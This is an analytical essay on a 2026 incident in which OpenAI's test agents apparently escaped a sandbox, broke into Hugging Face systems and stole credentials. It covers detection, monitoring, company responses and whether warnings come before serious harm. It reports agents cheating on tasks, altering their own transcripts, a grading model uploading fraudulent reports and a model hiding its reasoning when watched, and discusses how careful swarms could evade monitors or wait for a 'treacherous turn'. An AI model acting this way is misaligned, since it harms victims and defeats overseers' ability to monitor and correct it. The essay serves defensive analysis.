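People have missed or misread less dramatic cases for much longer. The moderator of the German wiki took nine days to remove the first posts as spam, but it was more than three months before the public learned whose agents had written them. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident involving Claude.

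More recent monitoring can be much faster. In the later OpenAI case that Rein links to, a person began reviewing the agent within about 18 minutes, and most of the delay came after that.

Human-directed attacks can be over before anyone has finished reviewing an alert. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security firm Sysdig recorded on 10 May. The attacker got in through a flaw in the programming tool Marimo. An AI agent apparently handled everything after that, and a database had been stolen within an hour. Kennedy says his customer did not notice a 14-minute attack until hours later. A response within an hour would have made little difference to either victim, but it would have made a great difference in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to gain control of several Hugging Face clusters.

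These times come only from attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so the typical delay may be longer.

### What gave the July swarm away

Wijk and colleagues found that by 20 July, the part of the store that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. The board's own messages and files made up only a small part of this, and most of the rest seemed to come from the agents' attempts to cheat on hacking tasks.

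The agents also left traces in public repositories, and the security company HiddenLayer based *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* on more than 500 of these items. Fetterman thinks the activity of OpenAI's agents on the open web can be fully traced through public records. Even so, the posts on the German wiki went unrecognised for months.

The agents' reasoning was readable and often frank. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website explaining the attack to general readers, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether it should join in the attack or in other cheating. A program could have searched for such passages and found them at the time. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its staff's everyday use of coding agents rather than on research and testing.

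Finally, the agents made hardly any effort to fool people. On this point OpenAI's review agrees with the outside investigators.

A human-directed swarm with its own infrastructure would lack some of these signs. Fetterman thinks the patterns in the last three rows of the table may also appear in attackers' purpose-built systems.

| Sign | Who could see it in OpenAI's case | In a swarm with its own infrastructure |
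|---|---|---|
| Heavy message traffic | OpenAI | Moves to machines the attacker controls |
| Files and messages on public sites | Anyone who looked | Largely disappears |
| Readable reasoning | OpenAI | Visible only to the attacker or to whoever runs the model |
| No effort to fool people | OpenAI and its victims | Depends on the attacker's aims |
| Saved results that later steps rely on | OpenAI, and anyone who found public copies | May remain, but in a less exposed place |
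| Bursts of activity, with pauses while the model reasons | The victim | May remain |
| Labels that show how agents divided the work | OpenAI, and anyone who found public copies | May remain |

Of the signs that may remain, the victim can directly observe only the timing. Investigators can use stored results and labels once they find a copy, which may be well after the attack. Timing is also less clear in a swarm than in a single agent, because some agents will be busy while others pause.

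Agents' behavior inside a victim's network also leaves traces that don't depend on where their messages travel. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists many parallel actions, repeated actions, paths a human attacker would be unlikely to take, and invented material in the logs. These traces can also slow the investigation. Lee says leftover code from the test looked so much like hidden malicious software that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure rather than try to tell them apart.

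According to Fidelis Security's account of an extortion case that Unit 42 investigated, AI agents used stolen keys to send their traffic through the victim's AI services, where it was harder to tell from ordinary use. Investigators could still recognise the work of AI agents from simultaneous requests to several models, files of notes passed between sessions, and code full of explanatory comments. The agents also tried to set up lasting access, but failed because a second person had to approve the change.

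An unauthorised swarm would probably still run on its developer's machines, where the company could in principle read its reasoning and count its messages. Cotra fears that such a swarm would learn to hide both. A more careful swarm could also avoid crashing a service, making unusual requests about permissions or breaking into a company that was monitoring its own systems, which were the main reasons staff noticed the agents in July.

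### The disagreement over altered transcripts

Some agents altered parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record from the one it gave the investigators. They could also both be true if OpenAI and the investigators examined different agents, since OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it observed and appears in a passage about both training and testing. Neither report establishes whether either explanation is correct. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published their own, and checking its claims was outside their agreed questions. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the altered transcripts with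 the logs its graders and monitors received, but its report doesn't do so.

The known alterations were easy to spot, so they probably hid little about the July attack. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but cannot rule them out. Hidden alterations are a bigger concern for later swarms. A company can catch them by keeping a separate record that agents cannot reach and comparing the two. Monitors that read the same record agents can change may miss the actions that the alterations conceal.

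The agents' reasoning offers some protection against altered records. They showed little interest in disguising it, and often wrote that they wanted to alter the record. Anyone who read the reasoning would have had good reason to distrust the rest of the transcript.

### What defenders have added

OpenAI plans to have monitors read the reasoning and actions of agents wherever its models have access to tools. It has already extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

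The rule about pausing may be the most useful of these changes because it addresses the failure to act. On 27 June, staff had confirmed what the agents were doing, so under the new rule they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the test. On 19 July, pausing within an hour of the alert would have stopped the test before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert would have come no later than 04:38 on 10 July, about five hours before the agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. The alert might not have prevented their earlier takeover of the sandbox on Modal, on the morning of 9 July.

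The claim is plausible because the agents described their intentions so openly. But OpenAI made it after studying this attack and does not report how often the monitoring raises false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand as a serious danger, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false alarms. Staff who had to clear each one within half an hour might become too quick to dismiss them. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning also cannot help a victim like Hugging Face, which had no access to that reasoning.

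OpenAI is adding sensors and network checks that do not rely on reasoning, along with decoys meant to expose intruders. Lee recommends that other companies also use decoys, such as fake accounts, credentials and servers that no legitimate user would touch. He argues that agents cannot easily tell these from real ones. A swarm that tries every credential it finds would be especially likely to trigger a decoy, even if it produces little traffic.

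Hugging Face's experience suggests AI can also help defenders understand what they have seen. Its agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. This mattered because much of the evidence was unreadable at first. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the team found the rest after decoding the attackers' files.

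The company first tried this analysis with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. Lee advises companies to choose and test such a model in advance, so that they don't lose time looking for one during an attack.

Hatagale suggests that other companies test their defences by replaying the agents' recorded actions and seeing which one first triggers an alert. By noze's daily totals, an alert at action 4,000 would have come on 10 July, before the break-in, and one at action 11,000 during 11 July. Hugging Face could not have seen many of the early actions, because they took place on the Modal sandbox. The test is therefore most useful for the actions from 11 July onwards, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hatagale adds that companies should check whether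 the same alert goes off during ordinary work.

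## Would a warning come before serious harm?

Serious harm here means lasting or widespread harm, such as a hospital network staying down for weeks or a swarm secretly corrupting an AI company's next models. In one sense, the July attack was already a warning, since people noticed it and nobody has reported major damage from it. But the agents in that attack left more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, so they may be a poor guide to agents that hide. Cotra doubts that later warnings will be as clear.

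### Why clumsy attacks should come first

AI models have become better at hacking gradually. On the test network The Last Ones, they went from completing fewer than two of the 32 steps in 2024 to completing all of them in April 2026. An agent that can do serious harm and hide it will therefore have many predecessors that could do only part of that. Companies run those predecessors in large numbers, so some will probably try something beyond their abilities and fail where people can see it.

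Hiding bad values is also difficult. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to acquire human values than to fake them, because keeping up lies soon becomes complicated. Some people use the name "sordid stumble" for the scenario in which a system with bad values reveals them by mistake while it is still weak.

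Human attackers have less reason to wait. A criminal who can make money from an unreliable swarm today gains little by waiting for a better one, and can't stop other criminals from attracting attention in the meantime. The operator of the Cairn campaign broke into more than 100 shops and left the control panels open to anyone.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "partial or ambiguous signals before catastrophe" as increasingly plausible, but does not claim that clear warnings are likely.

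### Agents that wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system might give no warning. In his example, a system whose goal is to please its sponsor works out that the surest way is to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Because the sponsor would object, the system might conceal the idea until it was too strong for people to stop. Bostrom calls the eventual change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence of good intentions, because a system with bad intentions would behave the same way.

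The argument about clumsy attacks is much weaker if agents can judge their chances. Agents that judge well would wait until they can succeed, so the public record would consist of failed attacks by agents that judged badly and acted too early. Swarms would then look easier to stop than the dangerous ones are. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that a superintelligent opponent would give no warning at all, so any useful warning would almost certainly have to come from a much weaker system.

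The July agents, by contrast, used the first ways in that they found and hardly considered how people would respond. This is evidence about those agents only, because an agent waiting for a better moment would have left no attack to study. Each July agent also had a fixed budget and would soon have stopped running, so it had a reason to act quickly. An agent that expected later models to continue its work could be more patient.

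Agents that wait until they can do serious harm have to resist every opportunity to attack too early. If they have 100 such opportunities and an independent 2% chance of misjudging each one, the chance that they never give themselves away is 0.98^100, or about 13%. But copies of one model tend to judge alike, so 100 opportunities might amount to only a few independent ones, which would make a warning less likely.

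A warning can also come too late even if it comes before any visible harm. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people may pass the point of no return without realising it. If a hidden swarm already controlled how a company trained its models, catching a few careless agents a month later might not help.

### A simple model

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that a share s of all incidents is serious, and that people notice a share d of the others. Each incident is then serious with probability s, minor and noticed with probability (1 − s)d, or minor and unnoticed with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). Unnoticed minor incidents neither warn anyone nor do serious harm, so they drop out of the calculation. The chance that a noticed minor incident comes before the first serious one is

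(1 − s)d / ((1 − s)d + s).

The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values.

| Share of incidents that are serious (s) | Share of minor incidents that people notice (d) | Chance of a warning first | Average number of warnings before the first serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 94% | 17 |
| 5% | 20% | 79% | 4 |
| 30% | 90% | 68% | 2 |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 0.5 |

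A warning is likely when few incidents are serious, even if people miss most of the minor ones. If many are serious, good detection helps less because fewer minor incidents happen before the first serious one, and people have less time to respond after a warning. If s is the share of incidents that are serious, the first serious incident comes on average 1/s incidents after the warning. At one incident a month, that is 20 months when s is 5%, but just over three months when it is 30%.

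The model no longer holds if s and d change, as they probably will. More capable agents may do serious harm more often and hide better, which would move us from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. Better defences would have the opposite effect. In the extreme case, agents act only when they are sure to succeed, so s is 100% and the chance of a warning is zero.

It also treats the severity of an incident as unrelated to how well the agents hide. The agents most capable of serious harm may also be the best at concealing it, so the first serious incident could go unnoticed. People might then notice a later, minor incident and mistake it for an early warning.

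Warnings may also come mostly from a different kind of swarm than serious incidents do. Suppose half of all incidents involve clumsy swarms, with the values in the top row, and half involve careful swarms, with the values in the bottom row. The chance of a warning first is then a fairly comforting 74%. But clumsy swarms would produce about 86% of the warnings and careful swarms about 86% of the serious incidents, so defenders could spend years learning from attacks unlike the ones that do serious harm.

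This is roughly the dispute about July. People have already noticed a minor incident involving an unauthorised swarm. Its value as a warning about careful swarms, or about swarms directed by criminals, depends on what those swarms have in common with it.

### When small failures predict large ones

Workplace safety specialists have argued for decades over whether small accidents predict large ones. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Herbert Heinrich studied around 1,500 organisations and concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If that ratio held everywhere, a manager could estimate the risk of a death by counting harmless accidents, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

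*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) calls it a myth that fewer accidents mean equivalently fewer severe injuries. Manuele could not find Heinrich's original research. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, had relied entirely on the earlier editions. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Manuele also criticized Heinrich for changing the ratio between editions without explaining why.

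Better data have since supported part of the theory. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) used 13 years of records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Those with more low-severity incidents were significantly more likely to have a death over time. But whether the numbers formed Heinrich's triangle depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity. Small incidents can therefore indicate a higher risk of serious ones, but there is no fixed ratio of minor to serious incidents to apply to AI agents.

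The likely reason is that only some small incidents share a cause with the large ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* summarises a paper from the Campbell Institute, a workplace safety organisation, which argues that only some near misses involve conditions that can lead to a death. In one of Manuele's cases, a plant produced a toxic gas with no colour or smell, and its worn-out alarm system kept breaking down. Managers refused to replace the system and cut the maintenance staff by a third, while supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air. Eventually the alarms failed and a worker died. Each alarm breakdown was a warning of that death, but even a hundred cut fingers elsewhere in the plant would not have been.

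The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore analyses minor incidents for signs of worse ones, as well as counting them. A review committee recommended this in 1978, but the NRC set up a programme to do it only after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Each year, reviewers screen about 100 to 200 event reports from power plants and drop roughly 85% of them. For the rest, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate how likely the event was to end in reactor core damage, or how much a fault raised that chance while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in a thousand, the NRC classes the precursor as "significant" and reports it to Congress.

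Several of the precursors that the NRC lists for 2024 were faults in emergency diesel generators. Such a fault does no harm while the plant has outside power, but during a blackout it could leave the reactor without electricity for its safety systems.

A similar analysis of the July incident would start with what the agents already had, including 136 keys from Hugging Face and permission to change its code, and then identify what still prevented serious harm. One factor was the company's controls, which blocked some of the agents' operations. Another was that the agents wanted information about a test and had no reason to cause damage. Engineers can estimate how often a generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a swarm's aims are harmless.

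Under the shared-cause test, the strength of the warning from July also depends on the danger. The July events are a good warning about further accidents at AI companies, where training can still reward agents for getting around obstacles. They are a fair warning about human-directed swarms, which can exploit the same exposed credentials and slow weekend responses. They are weakest as a warning about agents that deliberately hide from people, because the July agents barely tried to hide.

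### The precedent of computer worms

Computer worms are the closest precedent, because a worm also spreads from machine to machine without a person directing each step. The Morris worm of 1988 was a clear warning, and people responded by setting up the first computer emergency response team, but a wave of larger worms still began about a decade later.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. Low-skilled attackers probably launched most of the early worms, which often infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. These attacks served as warnings. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing security fixes on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. The next year, a change to Windows XP's default settings raised the share of users with current fixes from 5% to 90%. Email filters also improved. After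 about 2005, low-skilled attackers could no longer launch worms on this scale.

The most damaging worms came later, from much more skilled attackers. The US National Security Agency had used the EternalBlue exploit for at least five years, mostly for surveillance and counterterrorism, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Within about two months, attackers had built it into two worms that locked up data on hundreds of thousands of machines. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to an operation apparently meant to raise money for North Korea, and estimate the damage at about $1 billion. NotPetya, whose makers aimed it at Ukraine, did about $10 billion of damage, much of it possibly by accident.

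WannaCry was a near miss. An accidental "kill switch" in its code stopped the attack after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry was also an excellent warning about NotPetya, since both relied on EternalBlue, but it came in May and NotPetya followed in June. Even a warning that involves the same vulnerability as the later attack can leave users too little time to protect themselves. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a security fix.

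The number of warnings that came before serious harm depends on what counts as serious. The list includes only worms that some public source blamed for at least $800 million of damage, though Halstead and Righetti doubt many of those figures. Fifteen worms on the list came before the worms of 2017. But if serious harm means destroying data on a large scale, ILOVEYOU did that to documents in 2000, after infecting about 50 million machines, and the only earlier worm on the list is Melissa from 1999. Counting smaller worms would add to the warnings in either case.

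Worms are too reassuring a precedent for swarms. A worm has to spread, which draws attention, while a swarm can stay on a few machines. A swarm can also change its plans and avoid whatever gave it away last time, whereas a worm's author fixes its behaviour in advance. The early use of EternalBlue is a closer match for a careful swarm, because a skilled organisation used it quietly for years and the public found out through a leak.

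The worms also show that clumsy attackers can do serious harm. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and hurt companies even in Russia. Some of the people Halstead and Righetti surveyed thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they would aim their attacks badly. The first clumsy attack with a human-directed swarm could therefore cause serious harm.

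### What forecasters expected

Before the July attack became public, several groups had estimated the chance of large AI-driven harm. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), and Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers any kind of harm from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks.

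| Who answered, and when | What they had to estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 67 forecasters for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 to July 2026 | The chance that state-linked attackers making substantial use of AI would measurably disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026 | 4% at the close; it did not happen |
| 21 people surveyed by Halstead and Righetti, from July 2025 | The chance that a worm that damages data would do at least $10 billion of harm in 2026, if AI stopped improving | Experts about 12%, superforecasters about 5% |
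| The same people | The same, if an openly released AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful exploits within three months | Experts 41%, superforecasters 15% |
| Experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | The chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
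| 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | The chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks between 2025 and 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of the risks |

The 4% estimate is less impressive than it looks because it was the last one before the question closed, when forecasters had already seen nearly the whole period. However, no attack qualified even though the bar for "disruption" was low. A two-hour outage or losses above $1 million could have been enough. The question excluded criminals without links to a state.

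The most useful result of Halstead and Righetti's survey is the difference between its two scenarios. Access to the most powerful exploits roughly tripled the estimated risk, which suggests that respondents thought attackers were held back mainly by a lack of skill. The median expert did not expect AI to provide that skill until the early 2030s. Halstead and Righetti now consider this estimate conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos became much better at writing exploits in early 2026. The survey had only eight experts, so one or two unusual answers could have shifted the medians a lot.

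The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters when a major AI-driven event would come, supposing that one happens. They gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying that 25% by the experts' median chance that such an event happens at all gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. They most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the sources. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

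The survey of 272 experts is the hardest to apply to swarms. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a comparable scale. One of the five highest-rated categories included cyberattacks, but it also covered the development and use of weapons. One anonymous expert expected attacks by AI agents to be large but "likely recoverable if we prepare".

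Forecasts on Metaculus are slightly more relevant to whether a warning would come first. At one point, the site's users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 40% chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so these figures imply a 40% chance of a smaller disaster without a larger one. They do not show which would come first if both happened. On another Metaculus question, *Large GenAI cyberattack will occur in 2025* (2025), the forecast for a large attack with generative AI as an important cause was 19%, from only three forecasters.

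Experts tend to disagree most about the most serious risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers. Their estimates varied more as the tasks that AI could do became harder, especially on how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do. All these forecasts may also be out of date. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the research group IST, describes a survey of national security specialists that closed before the recent incidents of AI models escaping control. Even then, many respondents said that they had had to update their predictions in the previous few months.

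### Near misses that reassure people

People can also see a warning early enough to act and feel safer because of it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, had students and NASA staff and contractors rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure partly by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

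Whether a near miss makes people more or less cautious depends on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that, in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling, people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* calls the first view "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". The July attack supports both views. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out, which is a reason for confidence, but it was luck that the agents were not trying to do damage.

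Such warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. A business article quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) reports that several near misses came before every disaster its researchers studied, and that people ignored or misread most of them. Because the researchers started with disasters and looked backward, their finding does not show how many near misses were not followed by a disaster.

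*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting work on more capable AI, argues that to change policy, a warning must also come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and affect them visibly. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. The essay compares two earlier attacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security world. A 2021 ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline never touched the pipeline's controls, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying, and people remember it.

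By these standards, the July attack was sudden and surprising, and OpenAI's admission left no doubt that AI was responsible. But almost nobody outside the two companies was affected. Human-directed attacks have a different weakness as warnings, because people already expect cybercrime to get worse. If each year's attacks are only slightly more damaging than the last, there may never be one that prompts a response.

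The essay's requirement of a backlash against AI is too strict for some of these dangers. Worms became rarer without Microsoft's customers turning against software, and better sandboxes or faster security fixes could likewise reduce the harm from swarms without a backlash. A backlash matters more to people who think that no defence will hold against much more capable systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that AI companies might respond to a disaster by arguing that they need to build better AI faster, for defence. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises AI safety campaigners who hope that a small disaster will win the argument for them.

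## What companies and governments did after the warning

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The company has since made many changes, but outsiders can check only some of them.

### The shutdown

On 20 July, the day after the alert, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. It later removed the software store from the research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it. Sam Altman has since said the company permanently deactivated the model, according to a reporter's notes in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

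The shutdown was fast but not quite complete. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using this family of models was off, but six days later OpenAI found and shut down another version that was getting little use. The company had missed it despite trying to shut down the whole family, and nothing suggests that this version was hiding. Finding every part of a rogue deployment that did hide would presumably take longer.

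### The training pause

Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

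Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time. The attack was only one reason. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, a model that took no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing development at that level. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI might therefore have paused even without the attack. The decisions to retire the internal research model and remove the software store are clearer responses to the attack.

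OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after that report.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. By that test, two weeks could be enough or far too little. Axios adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time in future. In February, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, so different people may make the next decision.

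### What OpenAI has done and what it has promised

OpenAI lists many of its remedies under the heading "Changes made", but describes some of them as work in progress. The table shows which were complete and which were still in progress as of 26 August.

| Area | In place, according to OpenAI | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, without direct or indirect internet access | Isolating or replacing other services that agents can reach |
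| Monitoring of reasoning | Required when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol train or take tests with tools | Covering every use of a model with tools |
| Stopping a test | The most serious alerts page staff at any hour | A tool to halt tests across the company, and automatic shutdown if nobody responds |
| Training | More grading of how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did | Exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task |
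| Incident response | Misaligned behaviour can now trigger an alert to researchers and security staff | A framework for which behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides what to do |

Automatic shutdown would be especially valuable because staff found the message board in June and let the test continue. It would also work at weekends. The training changes address the cause more directly, because an agent that gets credit for reporting that a task is impossible has less reason to look for a way to cheat.

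Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with good practical steps but was disappointed by how little the company reflected on its decisions and its safety culture. OpenAI has not explained why its staff advised against stopping the test in June. It says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. JFrog, which makes the software store, helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings about the attack. OpenAI doesn't report any outside tests of the new isolation or monitoring, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the remedies.

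The best public evidence that the monitoring works is the later case that Rein linked to. Staff were reviewing a flagged agent within about 18 minutes but took another two and a half hours to stop it. If the new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts applied, they were about two hours late. This was still far better than in July, when OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face entirely.

### Incidents since the changes

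Many of the cases that made news after July happened before OpenAI introduced its remedies. The agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June, and their activity on the German wiki ended in early July. They show how much OpenAI had missed or not disclosed, but cannot be used to judge whether its remedies work.

The changes have not stopped agents from misbehaving. OpenAI's list of 19 cases runs to 6 October, and at least the latest case, that of the grading model that tried to upload fraudulent reports, came after the changes. No public account describes another unauthorised swarm breaking into a company since July, though a few months is a short time to judge by.

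There is a more serious doubt about the remedies in the case of Astra. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had described the model as "less monitorable" and that it had shown signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of being monitored. Blumenthal asked about technical changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", which let a model do more of its thinking without writing it out. Safety researchers have warned that these changes could make abuse harder to detect and investigations like the one in August harder to repeat.

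OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the July swarm depends on how frankly those agents wrote about what they were doing. In response to Astra's risks, the company now requires monitoring whenever a model of that class uses tools, in training or in everyday work. This covers more activity, but monitoring is less effective if a model leaves important information out of its written reasoning.

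OpenAI responded to the July warning by giving up a model, delaying its research and moving staff to safety work. It was much less willing to give up the next model, even though it knew that model would be harder to monitor.

### The dispute over the outside investigation

The August investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt is the main independent check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI set most of the investigation's limits. The company first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

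OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

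Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thinks these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. According to Fortune, he compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the records. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the new details of the attack scary but the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

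Wildeford is right about the time and scope, but "destroyed" goes too far, because OpenAI says it encrypted the internal research model and put it in restricted storage. Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the activity logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps in the logs partly to resets of the agents' environments, which can erase recent entries.

The investigators defend the exercise as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, supplied more data when they pointed out gaps, and let them question nine researchers at some length. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Any investigator, however honest, will face the same pressure if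 they need a company's permission to come back.

In July, before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR had proposed a more thorough process in which AI companies would routinely log incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder lists the access that METR thought such an investigation would need.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got in August |
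|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Judging whether the planned remedies address the cause | Outside the agreed questions |
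| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a shorter first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation did this well, and it corrected the common account that the agents were mainly trying to steal answers. But no independent investigator has yet done the longer inquiry into causes and remedies.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they ask the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

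The open letter's signers wanted a way to slow AI development if that became necessary, not an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its opening, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, raises the prospect that companies will soon automate AI research and doesn't mention escaped agents. The attack may have made people more willing to sign, but the letter is not clear evidence of a response to it.

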